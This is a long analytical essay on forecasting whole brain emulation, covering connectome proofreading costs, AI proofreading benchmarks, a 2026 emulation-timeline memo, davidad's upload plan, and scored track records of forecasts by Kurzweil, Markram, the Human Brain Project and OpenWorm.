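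At the same speed, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. A newer result from Google gives a similar figure. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) report that training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes reduced its errors by 4.4%. They say this would save 157 person-years on a whole mouse brain, which implies a total of about 3,600 if the work is proportional to the number of errors. That is a small fraction of Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, and would cost roughly $370 million. Proofreading alone would still exceed the $100 million for which Schons suggests recent advances could make a mouse connectome possible, unless protein labels remove most of the remaining work. For a human brain, cutting the proofreading cost to $10 billion would take a further 20-fold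 to 90-fold improvement.

General-purpose AI models can't yet replace human proofreaders. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) found that they did surprisingly well at deciding whether two fragments belonged to one neuron, but struggled to notice when software had wrongly merged two neurons. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models on the microscope images themselves. On wrongly split mouse neurons, where guessing would score 50%, Claude Opus 5 scored 73% and GPT-5.6 Sol 67%. Four worked examples raised the better score only to 76%. Smaller models that the researchers had trained for the task scored 89% to 93%.

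Specialised training evidently works. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) trained a single model on more than 700,000 expert decisions about tissue from mice, flies, fish and humans, and they report human-level accuracy at correcting splits and identifying merges. Tissue unlike the training data is harder. When Li and colleagues trained models only on mice and flies and tested them on human tissue, the best scores were 85% for splits and 77% for merges. Mapping a human brain would therefore require expert labels from many of its regions, though perhaps not many from each.

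Small error rates also add up. FlyWire's volunteers and staff made about three million corrections to roughly 139,000 fly neurons, about 22 per neuron. If software made each of those decisions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, only about a third of the neurons would have no mistakes. At 77% accuracy, only about one in 300 would. The software could refer doubtful cases to people. This is a realistic use for the model by Brown and colleagues, since its confidence scores match its accuracy on familiar tissue.

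*Autoproof* (2025) explains that checking an entire reconstruction is intractable, so laboratories proofread to a chosen level of completeness. An emulation that could tolerate missing twigs would need far less proofreading, but nobody knows how many it could lose.

### The 2026 memo

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, by the LessWrong user djbinder, puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest without AGI. This forecast rests mainly on Schons's "late 2040s", which he calls optimistic, so it is hardly independent. His date also relies on software to do nearly all the proofreading, so the memo's scenario without AGI still includes a lot of AI.

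If AGI arrived tomorrow, the memo says, emulation would probably take several years rather than several months. It gives these times for the main stages, which mostly have to happen in order:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning, emulating and testing a mouse | 2–4 months |
| Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months |
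| Total | 7–20 months |

The stages add up to well under "several years". The longer estimate is a judgment by the author, who expects failures, repeated attempts with mice and perhaps tests on monkeys, all of which are plausible.

The scan relies on expansion microscopy. The best current method would need about 900,000 microscope-years for a human brain. The memo reduces this to 16,000 by assuming someone can combine the method with microscopes that run 56 times faster but don't yet resolve enough detail. To finish in two to four months, a team would need 48,000 to 96,000 of these microscopes, and manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable ones a year. Technicians or robots would also have to spend 1.5 to 2.5 hours handling each of 1.2 million blocks of tissue, which is a year's work for 1,000 to 2,000 people. A rich enough funder could probably arrange all this, but not quickly.

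Scanning gets much harder if it has to record many kinds of molecule. Each pass can label four to six proteins. If an emulation needed a hundred, the team would have to image the whole brain about twenty times, which would take 320,000 microscope-years even with the faster microscopes. The memo says that extra passes multiply the cost, but its main estimate leaves them out.

Running the emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips used in many AI data centres, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. According to the memo, it would run at up to five times natural speed, and an hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a senior professional's. These figures may be optimistic. The Fudan team used about 14,000 graphics processors to run simpler neurons at 1/120th of natural speed, so the memo assumes a speed up to 600 times higher on a roughly similar number of better chips.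 Much of the gain is supposed to come from updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it, and nobody has published a test of this on so many chips.

The weakest assumption is that finding the rules would take 3 to 12 months. A model that can't learn needs only the rules for how neurons respond from moment to moment, which biologists understand fairly well. A model that learns also needs rules for how each type of neuron changes over hours and days. The memo estimates that measuring these changes would cost about $100 million if it took a million measurements, and $5–10 billion if it took a hundred million. It also says nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron. Its timetable allows for two to four batches of neurons grown in a dish, which may not behave like neurons in a brain. Someone who shares Byrnes's doubts about copying circuits without understanding them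 will expect to need many more batches.

The memo's timeline also starts at AGI, but it relies on superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person, to do the work. If superintelligence came ten years after AGI, we could learn little from the stages about those ten years.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested a longer delay. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technical and social obstacles will probably delay it past the first five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He gave no numerical probability and no later date, so only uploading within that period would count against his forecast.

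### Davidad's faster plan

The plan discussed in 2023 came from David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad. He called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "maybe even faster, given unlimited funding". The plan doesn't depend on AGI. A team would expand the brain, image it with a huge number of microscopes, and use machine learning to turn the images into a model.

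*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* estimates how many microscopes it would take to image a human nervous system in ten years. A nervous system of 1,400 cubic centimetres, expanded elevenfold in each direction, fills about 1.9 cubic metres. A microscope covers 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so this would take about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. That is 6 million microscope-years, almost 400 times the 2026 memo's figure for much the same job. Published imaging speeds account for about a factor of seven, and the 56-fold gain from the combination nobody has built accounts for the rest.

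Imaging with X-rays from a particle accelerator could be much cheaper, at about $3 billion for 300 beamlines, assuming it becomes ten times faster. But X-rays show the shapes of cells and can distinguish very few proteins, so they would be enough only if researchers could infer a synapse's receptors from its size and the type of cell. They could test this by labelling the receptors in samples from every brain area and checking whether shape predicts them. The test would be worth doing before anyone bought 600,000 microscopes.

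The plan saves time by leaving out most of the cell's chemistry. The argument is that people react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse much further than the gap at a synapse. Any other fast signal must be electrical, and voltages exist only across membranes. A scan would therefore need to capture only the membranes, the synapses and the proteins in them. One participant still gave about a 70% chance that labelling enough of these proteins would be an obstacle.

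Commenters objected that the argument covers a few seconds of thought, not the hours over which people learn. One pointed out that some learning in *C. elegans* happens in chains of proteins inside single neurons. Davidad largely accepted this and replied that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. His 2040 date is therefore for a much less capable emulation than most people have in mind, and isn't directly comparable to a date for one that learns. He has since stopped pursuing uploading, partly because he doubts that even uploads that could learn would be enough to protect the world from dangerous AI.

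Another worry was that the simulation would not match the living tissue and nobody could tell whether the scan, the model or the biology was at fault. The participants suggested practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish. Researchers can record all the activity in a thin organoid, then scan it and see whether the model reproduces the recording. This would be a cheap early test of the plan, although an organoid has no behaviour to check.

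The discussion's 2023 ranking puts modelling second among the steps that AI could soon speed up, while the memo describes it as the critical uncertainty. Both could be right, since AI may be very good at fitting a model once the measurements exist, but those measurements still have to come from living cells.

### Writing a forecast that depends on AI

A forecaster can keep these disagreements apart by writing two scenarios. Let *E* be a human emulation by the end of 2050, with a stated test that includes whether it has to learn. Let *A* be a stated level of AI by the end of 2035, such as systems that three named neuroscientists agree can do all the computer-based work of their laboratories. Then

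P(*E*) = P(*A*) × P(*E* if *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*E* if not *A*)

With numbers chosen only for illustration:

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of emulation by 2050 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the stated level by 2035 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| It does not | 50% | 6% | 3% |
| Combined | | | 18% |

Someone who thinks fast AI progress is less likely can replace the 50% with 20% and get about 11%, while 80% gives about 25%. Changing the 30% makes more difference here: at 10% the combined chance is 8%, and at 70% it is 38%. Two people can therefore agree about AI and still disagree about emulation, if one expects the experiments on living neurons to go quickly and the other doesn't.

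The 6% has to account for existing tools like PATHFINDER and for AI that reaches the stated level in 2036 or later. The 30% has to account for whether anyone would still pay for an emulation when AI can do the same work for far less. Publishing all the numbers also makes the forecast easier to score. If AI reaches the stated level in 2033, judges can score the 30% in 2050 and ignore the 6%, but they can score the combined 18% whenever AI reaches that level, or even if it never does.

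Forecasters can revise the 30% long before then. If a team using AI could predict how the synapses of one type of neuron change over a day, in living tissue that the team had not used to build its model, the memo's timetable would look much more realistic. They should lower the 30% if AI becomes very good at other kinds of research but nobody manages this.

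## How futurists' forecasts have turned out

Futurists forecast technology across many fields, usually from long-run trends. One way to judge a futurist's predicted date for brain emulation is to check how that person's earlier forecasts turned out. Ray Kurzweil is the obvious person to check because he has published hundreds of dated forecasts since the 1980s and graded many of them himself. Most are about computers and gadgets, so his forecasts about the brain need a separate score.

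The scores below follow one rule:

- Met: everything the forecast claims was true by the end of the period it names.
- Partly met: at least half of it was true by then.
- Missed: less than half was true by then, even if the rest followed soon after.
- Not yet due: the period has not ended.
- Too vague to score: people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

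Each forecast is checked for vagueness first, so it can be judged too vague to score before its date arrives. "The mid 2020s" is read generously, as lasting through the end of 2026.

### Kurzweil's forecasts about the brain

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* has separate predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil reprinted and graded the 2009 predictions in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). The table's account of the book's view of uploading comes from a critic's summary in Mind Matters (2021). The 2001 forecasts come from Kurzweil's *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The later ones come from interviews, a public reply to critics and his 2024 book.

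| Made | Forecast | Due | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | "Research has been initiated on reverse-engineering the human brain", with scans of dead and living brains | 2009 | Met |
| 1999 | Supercomputers match the brain's hardware capacity, 20 petaflops | 2009 | Missed |
| 1999 | "Significant progress" in reverse-engineering the brain from scans | 2019 | Too vague |
| 1999 | People can scan their brains and upload them (critic's summary) | About 2030 | Not yet due |
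| 2001 | $1,000 buys enough computing to emulate a brain | 2020 | Missed |
| 2001 | "Detailed models" of the brain's several hundred regions | July 2031 | Not yet due |
| 2005 | "Effective models for all of the brain" | End of 2026 | Missed, as argued below |
| 2010 | Researchers understand the brain's "basic principles of operation" | 2030 | Too vague |
| 2013 | A "functioning artificial brain" | 2029 | Too vague |
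| 2024 | People connect their neocortex to the cloud | 2030s | Not yet due |
| 2024 | Someone can make a copy of a person (newspaper's summary) | 2040s | Too vague |

Only four of these are both due and clear enough to score, and Kurzweil got one of them right. It required only that research be "initiated" by 2009, and Kurzweil marked it correct on that basis. Researchers were already scanning human brains with MRI in 1999, so it is hard to see how this prediction could have failed. His evidence included an algorithm that traced connections in living brains from MRI scans, and a gene map of the human brain that the Allen Institute had begun. He also counted one project's forecast that it would simulate a human-sized neocortex by 2018 as evidence (the next section covers such projects).

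Kurzweil's hardware forecasts were specific enough to be proved wrong. He graded his 20-petaflop prediction "essentially correct", although the supercomputer he gave as an example then ran at a little over 1 petaflop (a million billion calculations a second) and IBM expected its 20-petaflop machine to begin work in 2012.

The $1,000 forecast missed by more, according to his own figures. He reported in 2010 that $1,000 could buy about a trillion calculations a second. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), says that computing per dollar doubles about every sixteen months. There are 8.25 such doublings in the eleven years from 2009 to 2020:

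10¹² × 2^8.25 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second

If a brain needs 20 petaflops, as he assumed in 1999, this is about 1.5% of what the forecast required. At the same rate, $1,000 would buy 20 petaflops in about 2028. The forecast would then have missed by eight years, which is respectable for a computing forecast made in 2001.

### Effective models for all of the brain

In an interview that Econlib quoted in September 2005, Kurzweil called it "conservative" to expect effective models for all of the brain by the mid-2020s, and said people would then fully understand the brain's methods. He said researchers already had models of a couple of dozen regions, including the cerebellum. In 2001 he had also called it "conservative" to expect detailed models of every region by 2031. Either he had moved the date about five years closer, or he thought effective models would be easier to build than detailed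 ones.

The case for giving him credit depends on what he meant by a model. In his reply to Lanier, he wrote that modellers don't have to reproduce each neuron and can use any algorithm that does the same job as a large cluster of them. By that standard, some AI systems might count. Slashdot's *How Much Do AI Models Resemble a Brain?* describes work at MIT, Georgia Tech and the Swiss university EPFL on the strong correlation between signals in language models and those in the human brain's language-processing network. Language models this capable didn't exist in 2005, so a supporter could fairly call them progress.

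Kurzweil also has a theory that would greatly reduce the remaining work. O'Keefe (2013) reports in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* that Kurzweil believes the neocortex makes up 80% of the human brain and repeats one module of about 100 neurons some 300 million times. If every module runs the same algorithm, as he believes, one good model of a module would cover most of the brain.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Researchers can predict part of the brain's response to a sentence from activity inside the language model, but this could be because the brain and the model track the same features of language, even if they compute them differently. Engineers also built these models by training them on text, whereas Kurzweil had said in the 2005 interview that they would need to reverse-engineer the brain to get the software.

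Kurzweil told O'Keefe that the theory of the neocortex runs counter to a lot of neuroscience. It also fits poorly with his reply to Lanier, which describes the brain as hundreds of regions with different types of neurons and patterns of connection.

The word "all" is a bigger problem for the forecast. To be even partly met, it would need effective models of well over a hundred regions, probably including the hypothalamus, where the milk reflex alone took researchers about twenty years. Counting neurons instead of regions would make the test too easy, because by Kurzweil's account the cerebellum has more than half the brain's neurons and already had a model in 2005. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Science News that researchers have vastly more data on the brain than ever before, but the magazine adds that they still cannot satisfactorily explain how it works.

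With less than three months of 2026 left, the fairest score is therefore a miss. "Effective" is vague, but the forecast fails on "all" under almost any reasonable meaning of "effective". A lenient judge who accepted correlations with brain activity and shared Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex could argue for "partly met". "Met" is hard to defend, especially since Kurzweil also expected a full understanding of the brain's methods.

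### His current dates

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Ray Kurzweil predicts that AI will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that its text conversation will be indistinguishable from a human's. He expects people to connect the upper layers of their neocortex to computers in the cloud in the 2030s, and this to have expanded their minds millions-fold by 2045. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* notes that his expectations have changed little in 20 years.

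None of these is a date for emulation, because the extra computing is added to a living brain. The newspaper article *Tech prophet who predicted the iPhone years in advance makes alarming forecasts* reports that the book dates the copying of people to the 2040s. The article also describes highly realistic non-biological recreations of people, but it doesn't explain whether a copy would reproduce the workings of someone's brain or only imitate the person, as a language model trained on a diary might. If this article and the summary in Mind Matters are both accurate, Kurzweil's date for uploading has moved from about 2030 to the 2040s in 25 years.

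Kurzweil has given the date 2029 for different forecasts. When O'Keefe asked how long it would be before anyone could build a functioning artificial brain, Kurzweil replied that he had "consistently said 2029". In his books, 2029 is the date by which he expects a machine to pass the Turing test. He has a bet on that forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules they wrote together, so it can be scored. An AI system could win him the bet without anyone having reverse-engineered a brain.

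### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. His admirers often repeat the 86% total for the first two groups.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, was not satisfied with the existing ratings. He graded ten randomly chosen predictions and found five at least somewhat true, then asked for volunteers because he didn't want to rely on one person's judgment. *Assessing Kurzweil* divides Kurzweil's book into 172 predictions for 2009 and reports how the volunteers rated them on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people volunteered directly to Armstrong, and a separate group took part through the site Youtopia.

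Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* gives their instructions, which applied the same scale to 105 statements in random order. The volunteers worked in spring 2020, when the pandemic had made remote teaching and meetings normal, so Armstrong asked them to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

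In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu graded a different set of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu used Wikipedia's list as it stood when the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis cited it in an article praising Kurzweil's 86% record.

| Grader | Predictions | Right | Wrong | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% | 12% partially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% | 12% cannot decide |
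| Youtopia volunteers | The same book, for 2009 | 30% | 57% | 13% cannot decide |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% | 10% cannot decide |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | | |

"Right" includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true". In the 2019 round, volunteers rated only 12% of the statements simply true and 52% simply false.

### Why the totals are so far apart

Most of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and those of the 2009 volunteers must come from how the graders interpreted the words and what they believed about the technology. They graded the same book, and differences in how they divided it into predictions explain very little. Even if Kurzweil had left out 25 predictions and every one of them had failed, his 127 successes would still be 74% of 172. His leniency about dates doesn't explain much either, since counting only the predictions he called entirely correct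 gives 78%.

Some of Kurzweil's interpretations are hard to defend. He predicted that people would harvest unused computing power on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain, and he marked this correct. But the most powerful such project, Folding@home, ran at 3.9 petaflops, less than a fifth of the 20 petaflops he had specified for a brain, so the prediction deserves "partly met" at most.

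Other cases are closer, such as Kurzweil's claim that most portable computers had no keyboard by 2009. He counted phones, cameras and music players as portable computers. Someone thinking of laptops would mark the claim false, but his reading is reasonable because he had written about devices that make phone calls and give directions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also discusses how hard his predictions are to score.

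The volunteers may have been wrong too. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that some of them didn't know how widespread certain new technologies were, and that a vague prediction will seem truer to its author than to a stranger. The commenter also thought Kurzweil might believe technologies were more advanced than they were. Better-informed judges could reduce these problems. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes how Richard Albright recruited eight experts with scientific and industrial experience, who independently judged 100 technology forecasts from the 1967 book *The Year 2000*. A panel like that would judge Kurzweil's predictions more fairly than he or volunteers from the internet could.

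Splitting up predictions can also make a score look better than it should. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer had to grade this as two predictions and marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for predicting that most local roads would stay as they were. When several predictions depend on one trend, such as cheaper chips, they tend to succeed or fail together, so counting them separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

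Luu's 7% isn't directly comparable with the others, because it comes from one grader and a different list. None of the percentages measures skill unless we also know roughly how hard the predictions were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for betting against other people's bad predictions, which is a very safe way to forecast. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. According to *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky rated Kurzweil somewhere between "fine" and "mediocre".

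A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed testing how much skill a futurist's predictions involve by asking non-experts which of the futurist's new predictions they agree with, waiting ten years, and comparing their results with the futurist's. If Kurzweil attached probabilities to his predictions, people could also measure his calibration.

### Why success with computers says little about the brain

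The 86% figure is almost no evidence of how well Kurzweil predicts brain science. Of his 26 predictions about computers for 2009, only the last is about reverse-engineering the brain, and it required only that research had started. Forecasters who use his overall record to support his dates for the brain are assuming that the method behind that record also works for brain science.

He forecasts by finding an exponential trend and extending it. This works best for things people can measure, such as calculations per dollar. In his self-assessment, he argues that the same exponential law applies to "the understanding of the genome and the brain". But nobody has a unit for understanding, so there is no trend in it to extend. The trends he cites are in scanning resolution and the amount of data.

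He does have one strong precedent. In his reply to Lanier, he describes biochemists in 1985 who had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could read the rest in fifteen years. If the amount read each year doubles, then after *n* years researchers have read

(2ⁿ − 1) / 10,000

of the genome, and they finish during the fourteenth year. The specialists had given too little weight to the trend, and Kurzweil thinks many neurobiologists make the same mistake because they are absorbed in the difficulties of one small part of the problem. He may be right about some of them.

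This is a good reason to take fast forecasts for mapping connectomes seriously, since mapping also means reading a very large structure piece by piece. It gives much weaker support to a forecast that someone will explain the brain. Kurzweil made this distinction himself in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), where he compared reverse-engineering the brain to the genome project and said that researchers had most of the genome's raw data but had not yet fully reverse-engineered it.

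Brain data may also have grown more slowly than Kurzweil claimed. He wrote in 2001 that the speed, cost-effectiveness and bandwidth of human brain scanning were doubling every year. Yearly doubling from 2008 to 2025 would multiply performance about 130,000 times, but Zanichelli and colleagues report a hundredfold gain in neural recording for those years. The comparison is rough, because their figure includes recordings from animals and Kurzweil was describing scans of people. Still, a forecaster who assumed yearly doubling for neural recording would have overestimated its progress by a factor of about a thousand.

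Kurzweil's forecasts about medicine are probably a better guide to his judgment about the brain than his forecasts about computers. Luu quotes one from 2001, in which Kurzweil said that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year every year. Luu puts the true rate at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. The forecast missed, and according to Luu, Kurzweil has since pushed the date back by more than a year for each year that has passed.

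Luu thinks Kurzweil goes wrong by looking at the shape of a curve without asking what produces it. His example comes from computing, which should have been Kurzweil's strongest subject. Around 2000, Kurzweil expected chip progress to keep accelerating, while semiconductor engineers widely expected the recent burst to end, for reasons students were already learning in class. The equivalent mistake with the brain would be to extend a trend in scanning without asking whether anyone can turn the scans into a working model.

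Other futurists also did badly in Luu's review. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon at 10%, though he thought Dixon was much better than the rest on the big picture. Most of the others made forecasts too vague or too far in the future to score. People who knew one field deeply did much better. However, Luu took the futurists from a Wikipedia list and chose the specialists from memory because he already thought their records were decent. His comparison therefore can't show how much better specialists are in general.

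Kurzweil's next properly testable forecast about the brain is that researchers will have detailed models of several hundred regions by July 2031. Someone who wants to score it fairly could list the regions now and decide what each model has to predict. If the forecast is on schedule, researchers should have models of most of them by mid-2029.

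## How neuroscientists' and research projects' forecasts have turned out

People who work on a problem should have a better idea than outsiders of how long it will take, but they also have reasons to promise too much, because funders want to hear what a project will achieve within the life of a grant. The forecasts below come from neuroscientists, people who tried to model the worm, and two large research programmes. They are graded on the same scale as Kurzweil's, from "met" to "too vague to score". An official aim counts as a forecast if it came with a date. This is a little harsh, since funders sometimes choose aims they only half expect a project to reach.

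### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, began the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed digital models of rodent brain tissue, and eventually of a human brain. At first he was very cautious about dates. In 2006 he said that the project would probably outlive everyone involved and "may not be completed in our lifetime", according to *Mind over matter*.

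Three years later, in a TED talk in Oxford titled *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram (2009) gave a much earlier date. He began by describing his mission as building "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He ended by saying that it was "not impossible to build a brain", that "we can do it within 10 years", and that if the team succeeded, it would send a hologram to talk to TED.

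His forecast was due in July 2019, and it failed whether it meant a human brain or a rat's. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes him as saying "a human brain", but in the transcript the closing promise is only about "a brain". A supporter could therefore argue that a rat's brain would have been enough, though this is a strained reading of a talk that opened with the human brain. In 2015 Blue Brain published a simulation of about 30,000 rat neurons. Its largest model, by Schons's account, has 4.2 million neurons, which is 2% of the roughly 210 million in a rat's brain and 0.005% of the number in a human's.

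Ed Yong marked the anniversary in The Atlantic with *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019). He puts the 30,000 neurons at 0.15% of the rat's brain. That percentage is about ten times too high, so Blue Brain was further from its goal than his article suggests.

A listener could have worked out in 2009 that the date was too early, using figures from the talk and published computing trends. Markram said that simulating the neocortex took just a handful of equations and a very big computer. His team's IBM supercomputer could run one column of the neocortex, with about 10,000 neurons, and he said that the human neocortex has about a million columns. Simulating all of it would therefore take a million times as much computing power. That increase would take 22 years at the faster rate in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap and 38 years at the slower one. A budget a hundred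 times larger would cut this to 15 or 26 years. These estimates don't include the time needed to collect the data.

Markram also held others to a strict standard. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat brain. Markram wrote an open letter to IBM accusing Modha of "mass deception" and calling the work a "hoax". By that standard, a human-sized network of very simple neurons, such as the one at Fudan University, would not fulfill Markram's own forecast.

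A summary box printed with Markram (2012), an article in Scientific American, contained a far more careful forecast. It was that by 2020 digital brains "may be able to represent" the inner workings of a single cell "or even the whole brain". This forecast would have been hard to get wrong, and it is too vague to score.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's next venture, the Human Brain Project, as one of its first two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, first published in Nature, Markram said the project would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. In effect, he renewed his 2009 forecast and moved its deadline to 2023.

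The grant proposal promised less. It aimed to build a shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain" (quoted in Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*). The infrastructure was due by the end of the project, but the emulation had no deadline. The proposal and the stronger promise therefore need separate scores.

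Many neuroscientists had doubted the simulation from the start, and in 2014 a dispute over the project's direction became public. Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, and 18 laboratories left. On 7 July neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) counted 154 signatures that day. Others kept signing, and Scientific American later put the total above 800.

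*Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) called the goal of understanding the brain noble and worth a large public investment, but criticized this project as badly conceived and badly run. It gave no date by which the project would fail, so it can't be scored as a forecast. It does show that hundreds of people in Markram's own field had lost confidence in the project less than a year after it began. Markram says the argument was about how to divide the money. That was probably part of it, but the signatories could still be right about the project even if they stood to lose funding.

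A 27-member mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. In its March 2015 report, it told the project to choose "concrete and achievable long-term objectives" that fit the time available, to work on fewer things, and to bring back cognitive neuroscience. The board had voted a month earlier to dissolve the three-man executive committee, and Markram lost his leading role. From then on, the project concentrated on software, brain atlases and shared data.

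The project had received €607 million when it ended in September 2023. Pipa and colleagues say the EU provided all of it, but Scientific American reports that the EU paid €406 million. Pipa and colleagues' final evaluation, the European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment*, appeared in September 2024.

The evaluation is mostly favourable. Around 500 researchers produced more than 3,000 publications and built EBRAINS, a platform with about 160 tools for brain research and some 8,500 users by the end of the project. The project therefore met the part of its written aim that had a date. That part was not very demanding, since any working platform that researchers used would have satisfied it.

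Pipa and colleagues also say brain simulation is probably one of the project's most successful areas. Their main example is The Virtual Brain, software that builds a model of a patient's whole brain from that patient's scans. Surgeons in a French trial with 356 epilepsy patients are testing whether such models help them find where seizures start. The models represent brain regions rather than individual neurons, so even if they prove very useful in hospitals, they may be no closer to what Markram had promised.

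The project's cellular models fell far short of a human brain. Scientific American lists among the project's achievements a map of one part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who belonged to the project, said of its results, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Even a complete model would have run slowly. Pipa and colleagues write that supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network with cellular detail, which is too slow to simulate learning over hours or days.

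Markram told Yong in 2019 that political resistance had slowed the work considerably. The resistance must have delayed him and cost him money, but it can't explain a shortfall of this size. The million-fold gap in computing existed before anyone signed a letter, and no one had a map of the connections in even a cubic millimetre of human brain.

Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist Yong interviewed, raised a more basic objection. Markram wanted a simulation on which researchers could test their ideas about the brain, but she thought they would need very advanced ideas about the brain to build it. Her objection is strongest against a model like Markram's, which fills gaps in the data with general rules about how neurons connect, because a complete scan would leave fewer gaps to fill.

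Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, forecasts in funding pitches are likely to be too early, however much the forecaster knows, because competition for funding rewards the boldest promise that a funder will believe. If Markram had stayed as cautious as he was in 2006, he might not have won the money.

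### The worm that was due by 2020

The worm *C. elegans* has attracted optimists for longer than the human brain project did. In 1986, John White and his colleagues published a nearly complete map of its nervous system, pieced together from five worms. According to a history in the magazine Asterisk, written by someone who is also trying to simulate the worm, two researchers built a model in 1991 of how it crawls. Teams in Oregon and Japan announced more ambitious models in the late 1990s, but neither project got under way. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University published a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head but did little else.

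On 1 January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili announced on Twitter that his new year's resolution was to simulate the worm's whole brain. By early 2011 he and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, had assembled the volunteers who became OpenWorm, a project to build a complete worm in open-source software. (A resolution is not a forecast, which is lucky for Idili.)

David Dalrymple, who later proposed the fast plan for human uploads, was then working on a rival project at MIT called Nemaload. He wrote on LessWrong in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the worm "is still an open problem in 2020". This is a better forecast than most in this field because it has a date and a rough level of confidence. The problem was still open in 2020, so if "extremely surprised" meant a 5% chance of failure, his Brier score is 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

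Nobody disputes that the problem was still open in 2020. By then OpenWorm had combined the worm's wiring with models of ion channels and a simulated body, but Schons describes the range of behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. Dalrymple had expected an answer by 2020, the year Metaculus opened its question about uploading the worm before 2030. He had abandoned Nemaload, the project that probably inspired his forecast, in 2012, eight years before the forecast's deadline.

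BAAIWorm and the signal measurements by Randi and colleagues have improved the position as of 2026, though the worm is still unsolved. According to the history in Asterisk, OpenWorm made no substantial progress over the previous decade because it lacked data. The article argues that the tools now exist and that "this time we can actually pull it off", but gives no date.

### Why the worm's wiring diagram was not enough

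The 1986 map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts, how each cell responds, or how either changes as the worm learns. For decades, researchers had to measure these properties by patch clamping, attaching a tiny electrode to each cell by hand. With effort, an experimenter can do this to about three neurons at once. The worm's 302 neurons form 45,451 possible pairs, and each set of three covers three pairs, so testing every pair once would take more than 15,000 successful recordings. Those recordings would still miss most of what happens when many cells are active together.

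The Hiroshima team got round this by having a computer search for numbers that made the virtual worm react correctly to a poke. The trouble is that many sets of numbers will do. Suppose a touch neuron acts on a middle neuron with strength *a*, and the middle neuron acts on a muscle cell with strength *b*. If the effects simply multiply, then

response to a poke = *a* × *b*

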